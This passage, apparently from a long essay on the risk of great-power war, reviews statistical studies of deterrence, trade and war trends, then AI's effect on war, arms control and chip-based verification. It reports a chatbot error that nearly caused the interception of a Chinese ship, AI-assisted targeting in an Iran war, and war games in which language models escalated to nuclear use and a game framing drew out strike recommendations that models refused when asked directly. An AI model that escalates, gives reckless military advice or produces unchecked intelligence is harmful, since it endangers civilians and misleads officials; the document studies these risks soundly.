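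Most of this small effect came from civil wars. Benmelech and Monteiro found no statistically significant effect on direct conflict between two states. They report in their abstract that spending reduces conflict between states, but this result depends on including indirect conflict, such as supporting the other side's enemies. They think their method probably understates deterrence, because countries arm when they expect a war, which makes arms look more dangerous than they are.

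This is fairly direct evidence that making war somewhat costlier does little to prevent it. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear war, because the difference in cost between a conventional war and a nuclear one is far larger than any a 12 percent budget increase could cause.

Robert Rauchhaus tested the effect of nuclear weapons on conflict in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), using more than a century of yearly data on pairs of states. He found that war was far less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, although they took more risks in smaller disputes. War was more likely when only one state had them.

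Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller disagreed in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They noted that the earlier work implied that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using methods they considered better, they found no significant effect. The 2.7 million figure comes from the statistical method. Rauchhaus's kind of model estimates the effect that best fits the data. If no two nuclear states in the data have fought a war, the best fit is an infinitely strong effect, and the software reports whatever number it has reached when it stops.

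A record without wars can be weak evidence if it is short. Suppose the data cover 500 pair-years of nuclear rivalry, counting each pair once a year, and that similar pairs without nuclear weapons fight about one war every 500 pair-years. Even if nuclear weapons made no difference, there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing no wars. A single war would give the nuclear pairs the same war rate as the others. The Kargil war of 1999 could count as that war, since by most estimates it killed just over 1,000 soldiers, the threshold for a war in many datasets.

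Bell and Miller's data are too thin to demonstrate that nuclear weapons have an effect, but they may still have one. The comparison is also biased in both directions. India and Pakistan, like the United States and the Soviet Union, built nuclear weapons partly because they had dangerous enemies, which makes the weapons look less effective at keeping the peace than they may be. The United States, Britain and France were very unlikely to fight each other anyway, so including their years of peace makes the weapons look more effective.

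Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, but not more wars, between nuclear and non-nuclear states. They think this is because states pursue wider interests after they get nuclear weapons.

### Trade and peace

Trade also raises the cost of war, because fighting usually interrupts it. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of states that depended more on trade with each other had fewer militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force. But Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996), which covered 1870 to 1938, found that heavily interdependent states were more likely to get into such disputes. It found no clear effect on wars.

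Barbieri's disagreement with Oneal and Russett comes largely from how they measured trade dependence. Oneal and Russett divided the trade between two countries by each country's GDP, whereas Barbieri divided it by each country's total trade. For example, a closed economy whose trade equals 5 percent of GDP might do 80 percent of that trade with one neighbour, which is 4 percent of its GDP. An open economy whose trade equals 60 percent of GDP might do 10 percent of that trade with one partner, which is 6 percent of its GDP. The closed economy looks far more dependent by Barbieri's measure but less dependent by Oneal and Russett's.

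The GDP measure seems better for estimating what a country would lose in a war with a trading partner. But it also partly measures how open the whole economy is, so an apparent effect of trade between two countries may be due to something else that open economies have in common.

Peace may also cause trade, since firms avoid markets where they expect a war. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny allowed for influence in both directions in *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that trade did reduce conflict once they accounted properly for the size of countries and the distance between them.

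Most of these studies examine disputes, which are much more common than wars. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examines an earlier study in which trade, including trade with a rival's allies, reduced disputes. When the paper replaces disputes with wars in the same statistical model, the effect of trade disappears. This may be partly because wars are so rare, but it means the best evidence for the trade argument concerns border clashes and threats more than great wars.

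Erik Gartzke defends the link between trade and peace in his work on 1914, but he puts more weight on financial markets and economic development. *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) found that these, together with similar foreign policy interests, did much to explain which pairs of states stayed at peace. Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer had earlier suggested that open markets help governments show how determined they are. A threat of war that drives away investors is expensive for the country making it, so a rival has reason to believe it. If so, economic ties prevent wars by reducing the uncertainty that Fearon described as well as by making war costlier.

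Dale Copeland argues that leaders care about future trade, which poses a further problem for all of these studies because trade statistics cover only past trade. If he is right, American controls on advanced chips could weaken China's economic reasons for peace well before total trade between the two countries falls.

### Whether war has declined

In 1858 the English historian Henry Buckle wrote that war was in steady decline. As evidence he noted that Britain had been at peace for nearly forty years before the Crimean War. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, cites him as a warning to people who draw the same conclusion from the decades since 1945.

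*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) explains a test Clauset had published the year before of how long the post-war peace would have to last before chance stopped being a good explanation for it. The test starts from a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, who also devised the arms race equations. In the model, wars break out at random at a constant rate and their sizes follow a power law, so enormous wars are rare, but not nearly as rare as one might expect. Clauset estimates that, above about 7,000 battle deaths, wars that reach ten times a given death toll are only about 3.4 times less common than wars that reach the toll itself. Under this model, long quiet periods and sudden, very deadly wars are both normal.

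Clauset created many imaginary histories of the 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003. In each history, he kept the wars' real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the list of real sizes. He called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. The real history had 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, counting the Second World War as a war of 1939, or one every 6.2 years. It had only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. About 62 percent of the imaginary histories included a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, even though the chance that a given war would be large never changed in the model.

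If large wars continued at the slower post-war rate, the peace would have to last about another 100 years after 2003 to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. Clauset told Nautilus that a model that included where wars happened and who fought in them might shorten the wait.

Clauset's 62 percent is the chance that such a quiet period would occur somewhere in the history. That is the appropriate figure for a researcher who noticed the peace first and then looked for a cause. Someone who already had a reason to expect a change around 1945, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, could test that period alone. At the average rate for 1823 to 2003, a given 64-year period would have five or fewer large wars about 15 percent of the time. This is better evidence for a change, but still not enough to be confident. He accepts that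 his test can rule out a dramatic decline but not a smaller one.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts over two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The conflicts included civil wars and some mass killings by governments. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend over the last 500 years, where the data are more reliable. They also calculated that the true average death toll is at least 1.5 times the recorded average, because the worst possible wars have not happened yet.

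Adjusting war deaths for population makes the past look more violent. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people, compared with the Second World War's 73 million in Cirillo and Taleb's data, but it killed about 1.7 times as large a share of the world's population. The An Lushan figure is very uncertain, and Cirillo and Taleb say it could be ten times too high. Adjusted figures are useful for estimating how likely a random person is to die in a war. They are less useful for judging whether governments have become more cautious, since a leader does not start a war twice as large because the world has twice as many people.

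Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, did find a shift towards less deadly wars, most likely in 1950, with the Korean War as the turning point. They also used a list of 95 wars but looked at the whole range of war sizes, not just the largest. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) also found a change around 1950, along with others around 1910, the 1830s and 1994.

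The results conflict less than they seem to, because ordinary wars can become smaller while the risk of a very large one stays the same. There are also enough data on ordinary wars to show a change much sooner. However, the very large wars matter most for judging whether great powers will fight again.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller measured how often states used force against each other, relative to the number of pairs of states that had the opportunity. He found that this rate generally rose from 1815 through the Cold War and fell only after the Cold War ended. He found no downward trend in how deadly wars became once they started. If he is right, the nuclear age did not make states in general more peaceful, although it might have made the great powers more careful with each other.

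### What so few great-power wars can establish

By one reasonable count, great powers fought nine wars against each other between 1816 and 1953, from the Crimean War to the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other. That is about one every 15 years. At that rate, the chance of no such war in the 73 years since would be a little under 1 percent. The decline in great-power war therefore looks real, although Clauset could not establish a decline in large wars generally.

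The calculation exaggerates how unusual the peace is, because it treats great-power wars as independent events and the number of great powers as constant. Four of the nine wars came between 1853 and 1871, and then there were none for more than thirty years. There are also fewer great powers now. In 1914 there were eight, which made 28 pairs that could fight, while today the United States, China and Russia make only three pairs.

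The record is even less informative about causes. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) notes that the nuclear revolution has coincided with peace among the major powers. But the years after 1945 also brought permanent American alliances and the rebuilding of world trade, and Mueller gives other reasons for the peace. With only one post-war period to study, no statistical method can fully separate these explanations. Evidence from particular crises, such as what Kennedy and Khrushchev said in private, is more useful here.

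The 73 years without a great-power war, like the decades without a nuclear war, are consistent with a wide range of annual risks, and any single figure would average quiet years and dangerous ones. Only one arms race between great powers with secure second-strike capability has ended, so there is almost no statistical basis for estimating how much another would raise the risk of war.

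## How AI changes the cost of war and leaders' judgement of it

Leaders decide whether to fight based on the costs they expect, and those expectations can change much faster than the historical record. AI could change the odds of winning a war and the damage the war would do. It could also make leaders' estimates of these more or less accurate.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens would hesitate to start a war if they had to fight it and pay for it themselves. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, might remove much of that hesitation. Human Rights Watch warned in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that leaders who did not have to risk their own troops might go to war more readily, and that civilians would then suffer more of the harm.

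Remotely piloted drones and other low-risk air operations already provide some evidence. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it did not need Congress's approval to continue its air campaign in Libya, partly because American forces there faced little danger. In a 2015 Pew Research Center poll, 58 percent of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists in countries such as Pakistan, and 35 percent disapproved.

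The poll doesn't show whether people would have supported the same attacks by other means. Researchers can test this with survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read about the same operation carried out in different ways. James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran such experiments on Americans for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) and found that drones affected support for military action, but that the effect depended on the circumstances. In two experiments on autonomous weapons published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop the weapons after reading that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Public opposition may therefore do little to restrain an arms race once people believe that a rival is in it.

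Drones may also make it easier to stop a crisis from growing. In war games run by Erik Lin-Greenberg, security professionals responded with more restraint to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

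But drones could raise the total risk of escalation if governments use them more often. If a drone operation is half as likely to escalate as one with a crew, but governments launch three times as many operations, the total risk rises by half. Governments may also accept more risk in each operation. In the earlier example, a small attack was worth 10 to a nuclear power, which would lose 5 in the fighting, so it would accept at most a 0.5 percent chance of a nuclear war in which it would lose 1,000. If drones cut its losses in the fighting to 1, it would accept a chance of up to 0.9 percent.

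Soldiers' deaths would be only a small part of the harm from an all-out war between nuclear powers, and autonomous weapons do not protect cities from retaliation. These weapons are therefore more likely to encourage small attacks that might lead to such a war than to make anyone start one deliberately.

### Attack and defence after Ukraine

The cost of a war also depends on how hard it is to attack. The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far of how AI affects this, although most of the drones there had human pilots and fairly simple software. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's military uses small AI models at scale. These are about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models and run on cheap computers that fit on a drone. A typical use is to keep the drone on target over the last stretch of its flight, when jamming may cut the pilot's radio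 link.

In early 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Drone operators watched the front almost constantly, so an army that gathered vehicles for an attack was likely to lose many of them before it started. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in June 2025 that Russian forces near Kharkiv were advancing about 50 metres a day, more slowly than the British and French had advanced on the Somme in 1916. Mines, artillery and poor Russian tactics also slowed the advance, and Russian drones badly damaged Ukrainian supply lines. Still, drones seem to have increased the losses an attacker could expect on this front.

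Russia kept attacking despite that expense. CSIS estimates that it had suffered around 950,000 casualties by then, including as many as 250,000 deaths. A technology that favours defenders may discourage a government from starting a war if the government recognises the advantage in time, but it is much less likely to stop a war that has already begun.

The advantage may not hold in other wars either. Most of the drones that dominate the Ukrainian front have a range of perhaps 10 or 20 kilometres, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Long-range drones and missiles would matter more there, and either side could use them to strike first. Ukraine's surprise raid on Russian bombers in 2025 shows how effective cheap drones can be in an attack.

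Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, leave open whether new military technology will favour attack or defence. They worry mainly that smaller wars could lead to a great-power war. Armies test AI weapons in these wars, and their rivals see the results and try to catch up. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share such knowledge. Small wars can also draw great powers in on opposite sides, or damage relations between them through disinformation and changes of alliance. In 2024 there were 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state, the most in any year since records began in 1946.

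For a small war that escalates directly, Kempkey and colleagues multiply four terms:

risk = *N* × *I* × *E* × (1 − *D*)

Here *N* is the rate of small wars, *I* is the chance that great powers get involved on opposing sides, *E* is the chance that this creates serious pressure to escalate, and *D* is the chance that they then de-escalate. The paper does not put numbers on these terms, but an illustrative example shows that *D* matters most. With 60 small wars a year, a 5 percent chance of involvement, a 2 percent chance of serious pressure and a 95 percent chance of de-escalation, the risk is 0.3 percent a year. If *D* falls from 95 to 90 percent, the risk doubles, as it would if there were twice as many small wars.

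Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to make crises harder to calm. No Cold War proxy war grew into a great-power war, which they credit to direct communication between the superpowers, hours to decide, shared knowledge of nuclear red lines, and patrons' freedom to disown their clients' actions. Automated weapons could leave less time to decide and make it harder to deny involvement.

They conclude that more small wars would probably raise the chance of a great-power war as AI improves. They do not claim that the increase would be large, and they do not estimate the risk itself. If none of the dozens of Cold War proxy wars turned into a great-power war, the danger may have been well managed, but it may also have been small all along.

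### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

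According to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this result into a standard intelligence report. Readers apparently took the report for ordinary intelligence work because its format was familiar.

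Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. Its account relies on four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to its questions.

One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded, without help from AI, that a Chinese ship called the Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing. China was furious, but there was no fighting. But China had agreed to that inspection, and its navy was much weaker then. An armed boarding during a war would have been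 more dangerous, especially if someone on either ship had opened fire.

The officers who handled the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983 knew they were looking at a machine's output and had reasons to doubt it. In 2026 the second use of AI hid the first. According to CNN, different parts of the American military and intelligence services use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Officials caught this error by going back to the evidence, which takes time. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force and to speed up the use of intelligence.

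### AI targeting in the war with Iran

AI also helped the United States choose targets in Iran, through Palantir's Maven system, which combines intelligence from many sources. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven produced hundreds of sets of coordinates in the first 24 hours, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time.

One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had worked from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says in its headline that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. Both accounts could be true if one office recorded the change and another never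 saw the note.

How far AI was to blame is still disputed. American officials quoted in the press have cited ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, as well as old intelligence. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Stale Imagery* coverage of the strike in September. By late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings or said publicly whether a person checked the target.

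The role of Anthropic's Claude, a language model that reportedly ran within Maven, is also uncertain. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that the U.S. used Anthropic's tools in its attack on Iran, hours after President Trump announced that the government would stop using them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school, according to The Next Web.

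Old data can cause disasters without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA misidentified the building and military databases did not show the embassy's new location. AI makes such errors more dangerous mainly by increasing the number of targets. At a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, an error rate of 1 percent would mean ten mistakes. If one person needed an hour to check each target, keeping up would take 42 people on duty at all times, though planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war.

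Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. Software that produces targets faster is a poor substitute for these specialists if it leaves fewer people with more targets to check.

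The speed of the opening strikes could also affect how leaders estimate the cost of the next war. A government that can hit 1,000 targets in a day may expect a short war, much as German planners in 1914 hoped a quick campaign would spare them a long war. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the campaign against Iran gives little idea of what an attack on China or Russia would cost.

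### War games played by language models

In a crisis, some officials may ask AI what to do as well as what is happening. Researchers have tried to predict this advice by having language models play leaders in simulated conflicts.

Early tests, on language models that are now long out of date, gave worrying results. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues tested models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

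In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in scenarios that included a threatened alliance, a contest over resources and the fear of a first strike. Each turn, both players announced their intentions and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. The simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

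| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases, and two were accidents in the simulation. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. But no model ever made even a small concession, although eight of the roughly 30 options were concessions or forms of surrender. Nuclear threats and attacks were also poor deterrents, since the opponent backed down after only 25 percent of them.

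GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Deadlines may not explain all of this difference, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. Even so, a model that seems cautious in an ordinary test may give very different advice when its side faces defeat by a fixed date.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models' advice more directly. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models chose a course of action from a fixed list, and the researchers repeated every question five times with the options in a different order, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly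 all of these were threats, and the share of answers recommending nuclear use was below 2 percent for every model.

These figures look far less alarming than Payne's, but the two studies count different things. Payne counted the games in which a model used a nuclear weapon, and games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 percent chance of using one each turn would do so in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. That is still well below the 64 to 86 percent in Payne's games, so the set-up must have mattered too. His models were playing to win against an opponent that kept escalating, and some of their instructions described a declining power or an opportunity that might not come again.

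The answers in the benchmark were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and in 24 percent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The answers also varied widely by country. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies, and some of the models' explanations referred to those policies.

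Models that were cautious in a crisis were not always willing to limit weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it rejected cooperation in the arms control scenarios more often than most of the other models. The multiple-choice format may have contributed. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a sample of the questions, every alternative the models proposed on arms control was a form of conditional cooperation.

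Even the language of a question can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in a board game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The rules made a nuclear launch the best move, and only the language varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The experiment used a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about launching nuclear weapons. A game can therefore draw out recommendations that a model would not give an official who asked directly.

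There are other reasons not to treat these results as forecasts of the advice AI would give real leaders. The players in Payne's games had nobody to consult, whereas a president can ask for more information, call an ally or ignore the model's advice. A military system would have its own instructions and secret documents, which could make it more or less cautious. Neither of the larger 2026 studies ran the same test on people, so it is hard to say whether they would have done better. Still, the results give officials good reason to test any such system repeatedly, with different wordings and deadlines, before relying on it. A model that recommends nuclear threats in a tenth of its answers could also make such threats seem normal, even if no leader follows its advice directly.

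### Better forecasts and misplaced trust

AI could also prevent wars that would start from a mistake. In Fearon's model, if two governments each think they have an 80 percent chance of winning, and war would cost each of them a fifth of the prize, no deal can satisfy both. If better forecasts lowered both estimates to 65 percent, a deal would be possible. Each government would have to trust the forecast, however, and an AI system that relied on one government's secrets and assumptions might just confirm that government's confidence.

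Better forecasts can also make a preventive war more tempting. In the earlier example, the declining state attacks if it expects its rival's odds to improve by more than 0.4. If they are about to improve by 0.45, a government that expects only 0.3 will not attack, but one with an accurate forecast will.

Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the Texas National Security Review, describes three stages in how far people trust AI systems. When a technology is new, users often expect too much of it and stop looking for errors. After some failures, they may trust it too little even though it has improved, which Horowitz calls a trust gap. With enough experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

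People who trust automation too much can perform worse than they would without it. Horowitz cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The analyst's use of a chatbot in the Chinese ship episode looks like a similar mistake.

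Too little trust in AI is also dangerous. AI might recognise a missile launch sooner than people can, which would give leaders more time to think, or it might identify a false warning. Officers who distrusted it would lose these benefits. Horowitz compares them to the Union generals in the American Civil War who were slow to adopt breech-loading and repeating rifles, although the weapons already worked well.

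The right level of trust in AI is particularly hard to find in nuclear warning. No country has data on enough real nuclear attacks to train a system, so developers have to use simulated ones. Attacks are also so rare that even an excellent system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If a real attack comes on one day in a million, only about one alarm in 100 is genuine. An officer who knew only that the system was right 99.99 percent of the time could wrongly conclude that an alarm was almost certainly real.

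Payne's games suggest a similar problem with forecasts of what a rival will do. The models usually predicted their opponents fairly well but made their worst mistakes near deadlines. In one game, Claude was close to victory and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, just before GPT-5.2 escalated and won. A leader could come to trust a forecasting system over years of ordinary diplomacy and then see it fail in the first real crisis, because a rival's behaviour in quiet times is a poor guide to what it will do when desperate.

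Horowitz expects governments that are confident in their second-strike capability to be more careful with AI in their nuclear forces. Those that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. If he is right, a state that uses AI to threaten its rival's nuclear weapons may push the rival into relying on AI before it is safe.

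## Whether rivals can limit military AI when they cannot check each other

Nuclear powers could agree to keep AI out of their nuclear forces until it is safe, but none of them can easily check what software the others run. If one side secretly breaks the agreement, the side that keeps it may be worse off than if there had been no agreement.

### Why thorough inspections can be dangerous

Fear of cheating is the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, but does not fully explain it, because a state can prove it is keeping an agreement by letting inspectors go wherever they like. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states rarely do this.

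They answer that inspectors also see things they did not come to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may show how to attack the base. For a deal to work, inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more from using that knowledge in a war or an arms race than from keeping the deal.

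Suppose a deal is worth 10 to each side. A state that cheats gains 30 if it gets away with it and nothing if inspectors catch it, so it will keep the deal only if the chance of getting caught is at least 67 percent. Without inspections, the inspecting state would gain 4 by attacking. Inspections raise that gain because they also reveal militarily useful information, adding 1 for every ten percentage points they add to the chance of catching a cheat. The inspecting state will therefore keep the deal only if that chance is at most 60 percent, so no level of inspection satisfies both sides. If inspections revealed half as much militarily useful information, attacking would gain at most 9, less than the deal is worth, even if inspectors were certain to catch a cheat.

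Fear of war can make such a deal easier. If the deal were worth 15 to each side because it also reduced the risk of war, a 50 percent chance of getting caught would be enough to prevent cheating, and the inspecting state would keep the deal whatever it saw. But leaders who already trust nuclear weapons to prevent war have less to gain from letting inspectors in.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They would also have had to question the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly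 used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq mostly obstructed inspections at such sites. American officials took this as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

States can limit arms without inspectors if their spies and satellites can see enough to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the great powers could limit battleships in 1922 but not aircraft or armies. How intrusive inspections must be also depends on what the deal limits. A state needs large plants to make uranium or plutonium for bombs, and there are few of them to inspect. But it can turn that material into a weapon in a small workshop on a military base, where the tests look like tests of ordinary explosives, so a ban on this step would need far more intrusive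 inspections.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The danger of inspections did not necessarily cause all of this spending. In the 1970s, for example, American leaders avoided limits on technology partly because they expected to win a technological race.

### AI in the "dead zone"

Most technologies have both civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the prospects for cooperation on such a technology depend on how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and on how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. They later applied this argument to AI in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

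Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and companies and armed forces use it for almost everything. Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships, but the same software can plan deliveries or coordinate attack drones. Nuclear technology also has both uses, since the same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, but it occupies a few specialised sites that inspectors can visit without learning much about a country's tanks and aircraft. To check a limit on AI, inspectors might have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using them, which are commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

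AI could also make other weapons harder to recognise. An automated warship needs no cabins or life-support systems, so a navy could put missile launchers on a crewless cargo ship that looked much like any other.

But governments can make a technology easier to inspect. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed space rockets and long-range missiles in similar ways. By the 1970s their armed forces had put missiles in remote underground silos, while their space agencies kept big liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. They did this for military and engineering reasons, but it made the two easy to tell apart.

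Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and AI companies to form a cartel that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Members could require military AI to carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips or stay on isolated networks, and they could audit one another. They would supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. Companies might join because governments are valuable customers and could refuse to buy from those that stayed out. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year.

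This plan is weak because a mark identifies only the systems that their owners are willing to declare. A state that wanted to cheat would leave the mark off, and inspectors would still have to search civilian systems for hidden military ones. The cartel would work best for weapons that states want their rivals to know about, such as those meant to deter an attack.

Vaynman and Volpe also accept that the cartel can work only if nobody can keep a secret lead for long or gain very much from cheating, and if the rules do not expose companies' secrets. If superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, cheating would be too tempting and the cartel would fail.

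Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence, because they think rivals could distinguish a project to build it from other AI work. If so, two states in a trust dilemma could each see whether the other was holding back. Such a project would be hard to hide, but a data centre that serves millions of customers can also train a new model. Satellites can show roughly how much computing power a state has, but not how the state uses it.

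### Chips that could report on themselves

Inspectors have sometimes avoided exposing secrets by measuring only one thing. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They point out that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can't yet look inside a neural network and show conclusively that it won't do something harmful.

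It may be easier to check the chips that AI runs on. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a protected processor to each powerful AI chip. The processor could report what the chip had done and guarantee that the chip followed certain rules. In principle, it could confirm that a company had kept a training run below an agreed size without revealing anything else about the model.

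Neither side would trust a processor the other had designed, since it might contain a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design it together, or that each chip could carry two processors, one from each side, and lock itself if their results differed. An international body would oversee the factories and take a random sample of finished devices for detailed testing.

If inspectors tested one device in every thousand at random, and a cheat had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of those. The chance would be 95 percent if the cheat had tampered with 3,000 devices, but only 1 percent for ten. Sampling is therefore useful for enforcing a limit on large training runs, which need many chips. It is a poor defence against theft, because a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model. For this reason,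 Aarne and Petrie treat sampling as one of several safeguards. States would also have to register the powerful chips they already own and watch for secret factories.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites an estimate that the hardware may take several more years to develop. Even then, a system for the most powerful chips would do little to limit the AI in drones, which can run on small, cheap computers.

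### A promise that would be costly to break

Patell and Guest focus mainly on a different problem, in which the United States seems likely to gain a decisive advantage through AI and China is considering an attack to prevent that. The United States might avert the attack if it could show that it would not use its advantage to threaten China's survival.

Neither words nor heavy spending on reassurance would prove much about a government's intentions, because an aggressive government would gladly pay to avoid an attack until it was strong enough to dominate everyone. A convincing signal has to leave a government worse off if it turns aggressive. Breaking a promise would damage America's reputation, but America might not care much about that if it dominated the world. Its leaders or their intentions could also change after it gained the advantage.

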